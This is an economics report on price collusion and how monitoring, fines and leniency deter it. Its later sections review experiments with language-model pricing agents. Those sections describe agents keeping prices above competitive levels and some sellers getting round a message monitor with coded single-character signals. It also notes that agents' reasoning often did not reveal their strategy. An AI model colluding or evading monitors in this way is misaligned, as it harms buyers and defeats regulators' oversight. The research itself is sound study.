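Producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms really charged, hoping that builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studied the effects of that decision.

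The authority collected prices for two grades of concrete from 18 of the country's 115 production sites. Their average price rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9% in the first three quarters of the year. Around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, concrete prices rose by 20–25% between April and July, soon after the authority published its first figures on 8 April. Prices there had varied between firms by up to 30% around the average, but by the end of the period studied they varied by 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

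Albaek and colleagues looked for ordinary explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and producers had plenty of spare capacity. Cement, the most important raw material, had become cheaper, and wages had barely moved. Prices rose less in the other two regions, Copenhagen and Northern Jutland. The authority covered only half the sites around Copenhagen, and the plants in Northern Jutland were mostly too far apart to compete. This fits the idea that publication mattered most where it let close rivals watch each other.

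The study had no region without publication to use as a comparison, and the authority would not share its earlier price data. The national figure also depends heavily on the Aarhus region, which makes up about 70% of the index.

Some of the price increase may not have been collusion. Stigler noted that buyers often invent lower offers to test their suppliers, and publishing actual prices would expose the bluff. The policy did not achieve its aim. The authority acknowledged that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen, and it stopped publishing actual prices in 1996.

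### When buyers use the information too

Chile provides a better-controlled test. From March 2012, petrol stations in the region around Santiago had to post their prices on a government website within 15 minutes of changing them at the pump. The rest of the country joined in stages by July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) used this timetable to compare stations that had joined with those that had not.

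Publication raised margins by about 9% on average, and by similar amounts at the four main brands. Luco estimates that the increase was worth about $27,000 to the average station in 2013. A driver who used the website to find the cheapest local station, instead of choosing one at random, would have saved $8 to $38 a year.

The effect varied with income. Margins rose by about 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Luco attributes much of this difference to how often people looked up prices, which he measured with location data from a smartphone app. Margins fell only once searching became intensive. In his model, collusive prices rise when firms detect price cuts sooner and fall when more consumers know what each station charges.

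The evidence on searching is weaker than the evidence on average margins. The app could not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on competitors, and prices and searching may each affect the other. The study also did not directly test whether stations punished price cuts, although the fall in competition is consistent with such punishment.

Information that mainly reaches buyers can lower prices. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* (2018) describes an Italian motorway where drivers knew nothing about the prices ahead until a roadside sign began listing prices at the next four stations. Luco cites work by Rossi and Chintagunta in which margins fell by 20% on average after motorway signs went up. Drivers saw the prices while deciding where to stop, without having to look them up. Luco also cites a study of Israeli supermarkets, where online disclosure quickly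 made prices more alike but lowered them only several months later.

Giving rivals less information may hurt buyers if the restriction affects only one firm. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, 2023) studied a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition softened and margins rose. They argue that this happened because a firm that can't see its rivals' prices is committed to its own, much like the slower seller in Brown and MacKay's model.

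### Cartels on a government register

States have also observed collusion by asking cartels to register. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) lists 14 countries besides Finland that kept some form of cartel register in the twentieth century. One was Britain, which kept a register under its Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956.

Finland began registering cartels under a 1958 law that prohibited them only in tenders. Other cartels remained legal until 1993. Officials sent thousands of enquiries to firms and eventually registered about 900 cartels, but they did not regularly check what happened to those cartels afterward.

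The study covers 193 manufacturing industries between 1951 and 1990. Of these, 134 (69%) had at least one known nationwide cartel. The other 59 may have had cartels that never registered, so Hyytinen and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for unrecorded cartels. The model uses the years with records to estimate how likely a cartel was to form and to survive, then applies those probabilities to the years without records.

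By this estimate, nearly all of Finnish manufacturing had cartels by the end of the 1980s, largely because cartels tended to last once they had formed. The estimate depends on whether recorded cases are a good guide to unrecorded ones, but even the known cartels were very common. Cartels also seem to have raised prices, since industries more likely to have one had higher margins.

Legal cartels could write down terms that illegal cartels have to hide. Among the nationwide manufacturing cartels, 71% fixed prices and 46% divided the market, with some doing both. Of the 71 contracts with available data on these clauses, 30% had clauses on monitoring, 17% on enforcement and 18% on fines. An earlier study, *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2013), sorted the terms of 109 contracts into 18 kinds of clause. A third of these kinds were about raising profits, and the rest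 dealt with threats to the cartel's stability.

Cartels chose their contracts partly according to what firms could observe. In *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) examined 898 cartels and found that cartels that only fixed prices were more common where demand came from retail buyers. Stigler's theory predicts this, because a discount to many small customers is hard to keep secret. Cartels that set production or sales quotas were more common where the buyers were mainly industrial, and these cartels more often wrote monitoring and fines into their contracts.

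Although they were legal, the Finnish cartels mostly had to police themselves. A penalty that a court upholds can make a high price the dominant strategy, but former officials could recall only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, from the early 1980s. The court awarded damages, and the case helped prompt a 1988 law that made penalties in cartel contracts void. Some contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, but there is no public record of how often firms used it.

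Legality made it easier for firms to monitor each other. Stigler thought the ideal protection against secret price cuts was to fix market shares and inspect each firm's output, where inspection is practical. He noted that legal cartels used this method widely. Illegal cartels have reason to avoid it because it leaves clear traces in their records.

Official observation may have made the Finnish cartels more secure. Hyytinen and colleagues quote two heads of the competition authority, who wrote that registering an agreement had become "a sign of acceptability", at least to its members. Yet industry associations had opposed the original law and later attempts to extend registration, so firms evidently saw some risk in it.

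The risk took decades to materialise. Around 1988 the authority began a large project to ensure that the cartels on its register ended before the ban took effect. Even so, some of the largest cartels exposed since then, including those in road paving and raw wood, appear to have started while cartels were legal.

### What carries over to software

Finnish firms could meet, negotiate and sign contracts, so their record is a poor guide to how often agents that see only each other's prices will collude. It is more relevant to agents that can exchange messages.

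Human firms have found tacit collusion difficult even with excellent information. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities every day. According to research that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point to the high cost of failed attempts at coordination, and worry that pricing AIs will be better at tacit collusion than people. An agent that can reverse a price increase within minutes loses little if its rival does not follow.

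Patient firms can make up for slow detection with a longer price war, so speed alone matters less than it might seem. In the two-firm market, a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 gains about 7 per period until its rival responds, then loses about 11 per period during the price war. The price war therefore has to last roughly two thirds as long as the cheating did. If the rival's software notices the cut after an hour, a price war of about 40 minutes is enough, and someone who records prices once a day could miss the whole episode.

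Fast software can still misread a noisy market. Agents in online shops can often read each other's posted prices directly, so publishing those prices again would tell them little. Danish concrete is a better comparison for agents that negotiate privately or offer each customer a different discount. Publishing the prices those agents agree with customers could make collusion much easier. An authority could avoid giving rivals that help by collecting the prices and keeping them confidential.

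Agents might also be bad at the price wars that collusion in a noisy market requires. Tran and Yu's language models did not learn to wage them without help.

Buyers may have faster software too. In Chile, publishing prices lowered margins only where people searched intensively, and a shopping agent could easily check every price before each purchase. If most buyers used one, a price website might work more like the Italian road signs. But the agents would have to choose the better offer reliably, which is far from certain, since sellers in Affonso's simulation learned to exploit shopping agents' biases.

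## When monitoring deters

An observer can change what a profit-maximising agent does by making collusion less profitable, for example with a fine. If an authority detects collusion in the two-firm market with probability $\rho$ in each period and fines each firm $F$ when it does, colluding costs each firm $\rho F$ per period on average. The penalty needn't come from the law. A marketplace that suspends sellers for breaking its terms also imposes a cost, and its average per period is calculated the same way.

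### How large the fine has to be

Assume that both firms follow Harrington's rule, that they pay any fine and go on colluding, and that a firm that undercuts is not fined. Collusion survives only if

$$C - \rho F \;\ge\; (1-\delta)D + \delta N.$$

The left side is a colluding firm's average profit after fines. The right side is the per-period value of undercutting, which averages one period of very high profit with the competitive profits that follow, weighted by the firm's patience.

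At a discount factor of 0.9, collusion at a price of 1.93 breaks down once the expected fine exceeds about 9.6 per period (using unrounded profits). At a discount factor of 0.6, the threshold is only 3.9, because impatient firms are already close to undercutting. These firms could keep colluding under a slightly larger fine by lowering their price to about 1.80, where cheating gains them less, but they cannot sustain any shared price above 1.47 once the expected fine exceeds about 4.7.

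If $F$ is zero, $\rho$ drops out of the inequality, so even perfect detection changes nothing.

Detection is a weak deterrent, however, if it only ends the collusion, for instance because the authority can order the firms to compete and enforce the order. The firms then pay nothing and lose only their future collusive profit, as they would if the market closed. At a discount factor of 0.95, the authority would have to catch them in about 59% of periods before they gave up colluding. The prospect of a future ban is weak for the same reason, since at worst it returns the firms to the competitive profit they would have earned without colluding.

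Real fines may also be too small to deter collusion. Harrington (2005) cites an estimate in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* that a price-fixing cartel has about a 15% chance of being indicted in a given year. Each firm in the two-firm market takes in about 70 per period at the monopoly price. If a period is a year and the firm sells nothing else, the CMA's maximum fine of 10% of turnover is 7. The expected fine is then about 1, while breaking collusion would take 10.5 at a discount factor of 0.95.

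Customers' claims for damages add to the penalty, and US law sets those damages at three times the harm. But Chassang and Ortner cite Lande's argument that treble damages are worth about as much as single damages paid at the time of the overcharge, partly because courts rarely adjust awards for the years that have passed since then.

### Fines that leave the price unchanged

A fine that fails to deter a cartel can still affect the price it charges, depending on how the penalty varies with that price. This relationship is the subject of Harrington's model.

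In his model, firms meet to agree on prices, so an investigation will find proof. Buyers grow suspicious when prices move unusually, so the chance of detection rises with the size of a price increase and is lowest when the price stays the same. A cartel that is caught pays a fixed fine plus damages, which depend on the overcharge (the gap between the cartel's price and the competitive price) and the number of units sold. Liability for past overcharges accumulates, but some of it fades each period as evidence is lost.

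The cartel raises its price gradually to avoid attention. If the only penalty is a fixed fine, the price eventually settles at the monopoly level, however large the fine is, because once the price is steady, charging slightly more has almost no effect on the chance of detection and none on the fine. A fixed fine may deter firms from forming a cartel and can slow the rise in price, but it doesn't change a cartel's best long-run price.

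Damages do change it, because a higher price adds to the bill. The long-run price $P$ maximises

$$\pi(P) - \kappa\,(P-\hat{P})\,q(P), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta\rho\gamma}{1-\delta\beta(1-\rho)}.$$

Here $\pi(P)$ is a firm's profit and $q(P)$ its sales when all firms charge $P$, and $\hat{P}$ is the competitive price the court uses as its benchmark. The damages multiple is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ is the share of past liability that survives from one period to the next. The term $\kappa$ is the present value of what a firm can expect to pay for each unit of overcharge.

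In the two-firm market, a firm expects to pay back about a third of its overcharge under single damages if the chance of detection is 5% per period at a steady price and $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.95. At these values, the long-run price falls from 1.93 to 1.87 under single damages and to 1.74 under double damages. Treble damages would leave no gain from pricing above 1.47.

If the court used the unit cost of 1 as its benchmark for the competitive price, damages would be larger, but the cartel would go back to charging 1.93. Damages would then be proportional to profit, so the same price would maximise profit before and after damages. Harrington finds more generally that a lower benchmark leads the cartel to charge more, because the cartel can reduce damages by selling fewer units.

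A fine based on revenue can be worse than a fixed one because it acts like a sales tax and raises the cartel's price. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren) shows in theory that fines on revenue push that price above the monopoly level, fines on profit leave it at that level, and fines on the overcharge bring it below. If the expected fine were 10% of revenue, the best price for the cartel in the two-firm market would rise from 1.93 to 1.96.

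Harrington's result on fixed fines depends on his assumption that price changes, rather than high prices, arouse suspicion. He had tried assuming that high prices arouse suspicion, but this implied that a new cartel would raise its price sharply and then lower it over time. Cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine did the opposite, at least at first. If high prices also arouse some suspicion, a fixed fine lowers the long-run price slightly. That could be important for software, because an automated monitor can compare a price with costs as easily as with last week's price.

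The model also assumes that the firms are patient enough that none is tempted to cheat. When that temptation matters, the law's effect on prices is less predictable. Harrington's *Cartel Pricing Dynamics in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* finds that antitrust laws can lower collusive prices but can also raise them.

### Immunity for the first to confess

An authority can avoid much of the work of detecting a cartel by persuading a member to report it. Leniency programmes encourage this by reducing or cancelling the fine for a firm that reports its own cartel. The US Department of Justice introduced the first in 1978, and they are now the main tool for discovering cartels in most OECD countries. The terms vary. In the Netherlands, for example, the first firm to report could avoid the fine entirely if it cooperated, had not led the cartel, and came forward before any investigation began.

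Leniency makes undercutting more attractive. In the inequality above, an undercutter pays no fine, but a firm that has just left a cartel is usually still liable for having joined it. If it faces the same expected fine as its rival in the period of the cut, the fine needed to break collusion rises from 9.6 to 10.6 at a discount factor of 0.9, and from 3.9 to 6.5 at 0.6. Immunity lowers this threshold again, because an undercutter can report the cartel when it cuts its price. The cut will end the cartel anyway, so reporting costs the firm little beyond legal fees.

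A firm may also report because it fears its rival will. Suppose the fine is 40 and the chance of detection is 15%. If both firms keep quiet, each expects to pay 6 in the current period. If one reports, it pays nothing and the other pays 40. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 20. A firm that expects its rival to report should therefore report too. A firm that trusts its rival may prefer to keep quiet and preserve the cartel. Silence can therefore still be an equilibrium, but it now depends on trust as well as patience.

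If a leniency programme gives every cartel member a large reduction in penalties, firms may find it profitable to form cartels and report them repeatedly. In *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, Harrington and Chang (2015) derive plausible conditions under which a leniency programme leads to more cartels.

Leniency also works only if firms have something to confess. Two firms whose agents reached 1.93 by watching each other's prices have no meeting or message to report, and they may not know that their agents are colluding.

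### Experiments with people

Nobody can count undetected cartels, so it is hard to tell from real cases whether penalties deter collusion. A rise in convictions might mean that enforcement has improved or that there are more cartels to catch. In a laboratory, researchers can see every cartel and also run a market in which collusion carries no penalty.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put 156 undergraduates in Amsterdam into groups of three for at least 20 periods. In each period, everyone chose a price from 101 to 110. Whoever chose the lowest price won the whole market and earned that price minus 100, which the winners split if there was a tie. The competitive price was 101.

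Some groups could not communicate. In the others, the three members could talk for a minute if all of them wanted to, and use that time to narrow down a non-binding price. Some of these groups faced no penalty for talking. Others had a 15% chance of being detected in each period, with a fine of 10% of that period's revenue. The remaining groups faced the same fine, but members could report their cartel after seeing the market price. The first to report paid no fine, and the second paid half.

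| | Free to talk | Fine | Fine with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of periods with a price discussion** | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| **Share of periods with a price above 101** | 60% | 50% | 16% |
| **Share of cartels in which someone undercut** | 72% | 75% | 97% |

The fine nearly halved the number of cartels but did not significantly lower prices. With leniency, both the number of cartels and prices fell. Members of the cartels that still formed agreed on prices as high as in the other groups, but then undercut each other almost every time, and no cartel lasted longer than one period. Someone reported 78% of these cartels. Only about half of the people who won the market by undercutting protected themselves by reporting their cartel, although in theory nearly all of them should have.

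The fine deterred people more than its size would suggest. At a price of 110, each cartel member earned 3.33 points per period and could expect to lose 0.55 points in fines, compared with earnings of 0.33 points under competition. Many people still chose not to talk, perhaps because they disliked the risk or breaking what felt like a rule. Neither reason would apply to an agent that cares only about average profit, so these results may overstate how well a small fine would deter software agents.

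*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) used a market closer to the two-firm one in this report. Two sellers of similar products each earned 100 if both charged the competitive price and 180 if both charged the monopoly price. A seller who undercut the monopoly price by the most profitable amount earned 296 and left the other with 20. Pairs could discuss prices if both agreed to. In one version this was legal and free, though nobody could enforce any agreement they reached. The other versions added a fixed fine, immunity for the first to report, or a reward for reporting, paid from the other seller's fine.

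Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged so much more that the average market price rose above its level when collusion was legal. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further and brought the average price back down, but not below its level when collusion was legal, because the surviving cartels were more stable. Only rewards pushed prices down to the competitive level. Some people still formed cartels when there was a reward, mostly to report their partner and collect it.

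The rise in prices seems to come from people using the fine against each other. Someone whose partner undercut them could report the cartel, which cost both of them the fine. Suppose a cheated firm in the two-firm market always does this. Undercutting is then worth only $D - F$ in the first period, and collusion survives if

$$C - \rho F \;\ge\; (1-\delta)(D-F) + \delta N.$$

A larger fine now makes collusion easier to sustain whenever $\rho$ is less than $1-\delta$, because a cheat pays the fine at once, while a loyal member might never pay it. At a discount factor of 0.9, this holds for any chance of detection below 10% per period. The authority's fine then punishes cheating in the same way as the court-enforced penalty that can make a high price the dominant strategy.

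Bigoni and colleagues' 2009 draft supports this explanation. The rise in cartel prices disappeared when the researchers kept the fines but removed the option to report. When people met a new partner every period, and so could gain nothing by disciplining the old one, they used costly reports as punishment even more often. A purely profit-maximising agent would not pay a fine out of spite, so the threat might not be credible between such agents. But language models learned from human writing and might behave more like the people in the experiment.

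Leniency prevents this use of the fine, because cheats tend to report first. It also stabilised the surviving cartels, apparently for a different reason. People seem to have expected very low prices after a betrayal, and they were right, because a pair almost never formed another cartel after one of them had undercut the other and reported the first.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether leniency lowers prices below the level in a market where sellers can talk freely. They differ in several ways that could explain this, including the number of sellers, how similar the products are, and whether a seller can report before the others see its price. Results also differed a good deal between Stockholm and Rome in the 2009 draft, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one group of students.

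A later experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2014), varied the fine and the chance of detection separately. Under leniency, a high fine strongly deterred collusion even when the authority could not discover the cartel itself, because people were afraid that their partner would undercut and report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more. An authority that can set a high fine and offer immunity may therefore need to do very little monitoring, provided that the colluding parties distrust each other, which two copies of the same language model might have less reason to do.

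### What a penalty requires of an AI agent

The students in these experiments paid any fine out of their own earnings. When a pricing agent colludes, the firm that uses it pays the fine, which may never affect the agent's decisions.

A Q-learning agent responds only to recorded profit, and a legal settlement two years after the overcharge does not change that record. Even if a programmer subtracted the fine from profit when it arrived, the agent would lower its estimate of whatever price it had just charged. An agent that could trace the fine to the right price would still discount it heavily. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a fine that arrives 100 periods later counts for 0.6% of its value. A firm could avoid these problems by deducting an expected penalty from each period's profit, as Garra did in experiments with language models.

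A language model can take account of a fine it has only read about, but only if someone mentions the fine. A prompt that makes long-run profit the top priority does not specify whether that means the profit shown in the sales history or what the firm keeps after legal costs.

The firm can still respond to the threat of a fine by choosing different software or rewriting the prompt. To do so, it needs to know that its agent is likely to collude, and the agent's assurances, like the one ChatGPT gave Fish and colleagues, may be unreliable.

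Deterrence also requires the agent, or the firm, to foresee the penalty. An agent that learns only by trial and error learns about fines only after being fined. If it sets prices daily and has a 15% chance of detection each year, it will be fined on average about once every 2,400 days, which gives it very little to learn from. Firms could include fines in offline training, but they would have to know roughly how often the authority detects collusion. Chassang and Ortner suggest that executives, too, may not fully perceive the risks of colluding, and call for research to find out.

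The penalty an agent expects is what deters it, and that penalty can be harsher or milder than the real one. A fine does not deter an agent that has never heard of it. In Vending-Bench, however, Claude Opus 4.8 held back because of a rule it only suspected existed. An observer with no power to punish could deter a model like that for as long as the model believed the observer could punish it.

### The cost of false alarms

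A fine deters collusion only if colluding makes the fine more likely. Let $\rho_C$ be the chance that the authority fines a firm that is colluding, and $\rho_N$ the chance that it fines one that is not. A firm that gives up colluding still risks a fine by mistake, so the condition becomes

$$C - (\rho_C - \rho_N)F \;\ge\; (1-\delta)D + \delta N.$$

Only the difference between the two probabilities deters collusion. The table shows the fine needed to break collusion at 1.93 when the discount factor is 0.9 and the authority catches colluding firms 15% of the time.

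| Chance of fining a competitive firm | Fine needed | Expected cost to a competitive firm per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 0 |
| 5% | 96 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 191 | 19.1 |
| 15% | No fine is enough | – |

A competitive firm earns 22.3 per period, so in the third row the policy would take most of the profit of firms that had done nothing wrong. Some of those firms would leave the market, which would do little to help customers.

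False alarms also affect how innocent firms behave. Chassang and Ortner describe courts' concern that the law has a chilling effect, discouraging useful conduct that resembles an offence. For example, if all firms' costs rise, their prices will rise together even under competition. An agent that is penalized whenever its price moves with its rival's may learn to respond too slowly to costs, or to stop matching price cuts that customers would have welcomed.

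If collusion is uncommon, most of the markets that a screen flags will be competitive. Suppose one market in ten is collusive, and a screen flags 15% of collusive markets and 5% of competitive ones. Out of 1,000 markets, it would flag 15 collusive and 45 competitive ones, so three flags in four would be wrong. Even if it flagged all 100 collusive markets, the odds that a flagged market was collusive would be only about two to one. Chassang and Ortner roughly estimate that such odds would meet the "clear and convincing evidence" standard in a US civil case, but that a criminal conviction needs odds of about ten to one.

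Chassang and Ortner favour what they call safe tests, which a competitive firm will almost certainly pass whatever its market conditions. A firm fails only if no plausible costs and demand would make its prices the best choice for a firm acting alone. Some colluding firms will also pass, so $\rho_C$ falls, but $\rho_N$ falls almost to zero. They cite work showing that such tests don't create new opportunities to collude, even when cartels adapt to them.

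AI agents are harder to judge with these tests than most experienced firms, because they are more likely to keep prices high by mistake. The four Gemini agents that never moved from 3.00 would fail a safe test badly. A fine might still be useful, since it would give the firms a reason to fix their software. But an authority that is allowed to punish only collusion would also have to show that the agents were deterring each other from cutting prices, which the test cannot show.

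## Experiments on AI agents under oversight

An agent that only maximizes profit should ignore an observer who cannot punish it. A language model might still react to the observer, because it responds to the wording of its instructions as well as to profit. Researchers have started to test this by adding an overseer to simulated markets. Some overseers only watch, while others forbid collusion, threaten the sellers, fine them or block their prices.

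### Watching the agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports the most direct test of the effect of observation. The researchers put two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the two-firm market for 300 periods and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The basic prompt made long-run profit the top priority. Other versions added that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both "to ensure that you are not colluding with your competitors". The notices mentioned no penalty.

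The researchers also gave these notices to agents whose prompt included a hint that cooperation is profitable, and to agents whose prompt included an explicit instruction to collude. The table shows the average profit index.

| Prompt | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise profit** | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| **With a hint to cooperate** | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
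| **With an instruction to collude** | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

With the basic prompt, a notice that both behaviour and thoughts were being monitored lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.57, which is still above the competitive price of 1.47. The falls in profit could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are clearly separate in only one of the nine comparisons, in which collusion got worse. Agents with the hint to cooperate nearly doubled their profit index when told that the government was monitoring their thoughts.

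Garra found a larger effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, a bigger model, when he added a warning that the market was monitored. He used two prompts from Fish and colleagues, one with an instruction not to undermine profitability and the other with a note that lower prices sell more. With the profitability prompt, the warning lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, though six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price rose from 1.40 to 1.45. Seven runs per condition is very few, and Garra tested whether the difference between the two prompts was significant, but not whether the warning's effect under either prompt was.

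In a third experiment, reported in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three language models in a repeated market with two sellers. The overseer only kept records in one condition and intervened more strongly in the other two. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, kept its prices above the competitive level in all three conditions.

Reading the agents' reasoning would not have helped an overseer much, because neither *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* nor Anto and Vazquez found that the reasoning reliably revealed a pricing strategy. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), however, GPT-5's reasoning closely matched its pricing, even as its prices stayed above competitive levels.

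None of these experiments shows how observation affects AI agents when collusion is legal. A notice that the government is checking for collusion also suggests that collusion is forbidden and that a penalty might follow. An agent that lowers its price after reading the notice could be reacting to the observation, the prohibition, or the possible penalty.

No published experiment appears to vary legality and monitoring separately. Such an experiment would tell agents whether the law allows them to coordinate prices and whether someone is recording their prices, which requires at least four versions of the prompt. If monitoring lowered prices only when the law forbade coordination, that would suggest the agents were responding to the law, and regulators could expect monitoring to do little to lower prices where collusion is legal.

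### Telling agents not to collude

The researchers who tested the monitoring notices also told agents directly that it was "imperative" to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion, while keeping profit as the top priority. One longer version of the instruction added a description of cartels from Wikipedia. Another warned that fines or penalties could be catastrophic for the business. The researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-5.4, a much more capable model.

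| Prompt | DeepSeek 7B: price | DeepSeek 7B: profit index | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise profit** | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| **Also avoid collusion** | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| **Also avoid collusion, with the description of cartels** | 2.07 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| **Also avoid collusion and penalties** | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

The instruction backfired with the small model. Its average price rose to 1.90 and the share of customers who bought nothing rose from 13% to 30%, so the fall in its profit index did not mean that customers were better off. Two firms that both held a steady price of 1.90 would have earned almost the monopoly profit. The agents earned far less, so their prices must have been erratic or unequal.

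This looks more like confusion than defiance. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the model less rational. The model also set prices poorly when given other goals. When the prompt told it to maximise demand, it charged 1.84 on average, more than when it was trying to maximise profit.

GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the instruction almost perfectly, but the experiment's design may have made this easy. The researchers opened each market with a round of prices within 0.05 of the competitive price, to see whether agents would drift upwards from there. An agent that simply left its price alone would also have averaged about 1.47. Starting the agents at 1.93, where leaving prices alone would keep them high, would test whether the instruction can bring prices down.

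A written ban on collusion had less effect in a market where firms choose quantities. *Institutional AI* repeated Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which two firms can collude by each making only one of two goods. It tested six pairings of models, three of them between models from different providers, with 90 runs in total for each set of rules. One set was a fixed written "constitution" against collusion, placed in the prompt but not enforced. It did not reliably reduce collusion compared with having no rules.

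The ban may have worked for GPT-5.4 and not here because the models and the wording were different, or because market division is harder for an agent to recognise as collusion. A firm that stops making the good it produces less efficiently could easily describe that as ordinary business sense.

### Threatening to revoke a licence

In the workshop paper *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) combined a monitor with a threat. They tested the monitor on only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded an unnamed metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. A matched pair traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, and the researchers took 90 as the competitive price.

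Sellers could send each other one message per round. In the monitored version, sellers read in their prompt that the exchange was monitoring these messages and would revoke the trading licence of any seller it found colluding. Another language model scored the messages from 1 to 4. If it gave a 4, the exchange limited all sellers to five-character messages for the rest of the auction, but it never revoked a licence.

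| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages between sellers** | 87.71 | 86.18–89.69 |
| **Messages** | 90.52 | 88.06–92.87 |
| **Messages and a monitor** | 86.24 | 85.15–87.30 |
| **Messages and pressure for profit** | 96.26 | 95.84–96.60 |
| **Messages, a monitor and pressure for profit** | 96.16 | 95.65–96.55 |

The monitor lowered the average trade price by about 4. Without the monitor, sellers' asking prices were clearly above the competitive level, but the average trade price was close to 90 and not clearly above that level. The monitor therefore pushed trade prices below the competitive level rather than breaking up a successful cartel.

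It is also unclear how much of the fall in price came from the threat. Sellers began by discussing prices openly, but the monitor soon limited their messages to five characters. When sellers had no messages and no monitor, the price was 87.71, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for the monitored condition. Losing the ability to talk could therefore explain most of the difference. Testing the threat would require a version in which the monitor warns sellers but never restricts their messages.

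After the restriction, some sellers kept trying to coordinate by using single characters such as "~" or "↓", which the researchers interpreted as proposals to hold or lower the price. One seller planned a message to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The monitor checked only messages, so sellers could still signal each other through their asking prices.

In the version where the firm pressured agents over their margins, the average trade price rose to about 96 with or without a monitor. The pressure came in a message from the chief executive, which said that management was tracking the average price of the agent's trades and would decommission an agent that did not maintain healthy margins.

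Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers prioritized satisfying the chief executive over avoiding the monitor. But the message tied the agents' survival to high prices, so each seller had a reason to hold out for a high price even without colluding. The researchers accept that this might not be collusion. They also drew the first asking prices at random from between 95 and 100, so a seller only had to refuse to lower its price to keep it high. Total profit was no higher than without the pressure, as one would expect if high asking prices lost the sellers trades.

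The two threats were also unequal, because losing a licence depended on a monitor detecting collusion, while management would see every price. To influence agents in this position, an authority has to give the firm a reason to change its instructions to them.

### Fines and damages

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also tested fines that were actually deducted from profit. The same small DeepSeek model played a "warden" that received the firms' prices and profits and could fine any firm in each period. The tests used either two or three firms, with the basic prompt, the hint to cooperate and the instruction to collude.

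The fines had no consistent effect. The profit index fell in three of the six set-ups and rose in the other three. With two firms and the basic prompt, it fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. With three firms, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31.

The fines were probably too small to break collusion. The warden was instructed to fine the firms as little as possible and to have minimal impact on their profits. In the two-firm market with the basic prompt, the average price was 1.64 and fines took about 4% of profit, or a little over 1 per period. At a discount factor of 0.95, breaking collusion at that price would require an expected fine of about 6 per period, even if the warden never fined a firm for undercutting. The experiment therefore shows that a reluctant warden fails, but it does not show what a harsher one would do.

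Garra designed a penalty that grows with the harm. It is based on Harrington's model of cartel damages. If a firm's profit before penalties is $\pi$, it receives

$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \phi X.$$

Here $X$ is the firm's accumulated overcharge from pricing above the competitive level, and $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price. The agents knew nothing about the formula and saw only their profit after the deduction. The deduction avoids the long delay before a real fine.

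The table compares this penalty with Garra's other treatments. The treatment in the last row adds a third seller that picks a random price around 1.47 each period, which lowers the competitive price to about 1.38.

| Treatment | Price, profitability prompt | Runs above competitive price | Price, undercutting prompt | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
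| **Warning** | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| **Damages** | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| **Random third seller** | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

Under the profitability prompt, damages lowered the price to near the competitive level. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. The agents apparently learned that high prices had become less profitable, much as they would have learned about a change in demand. This is good evidence that a sanction can work on a language model that has not detected the regulator.

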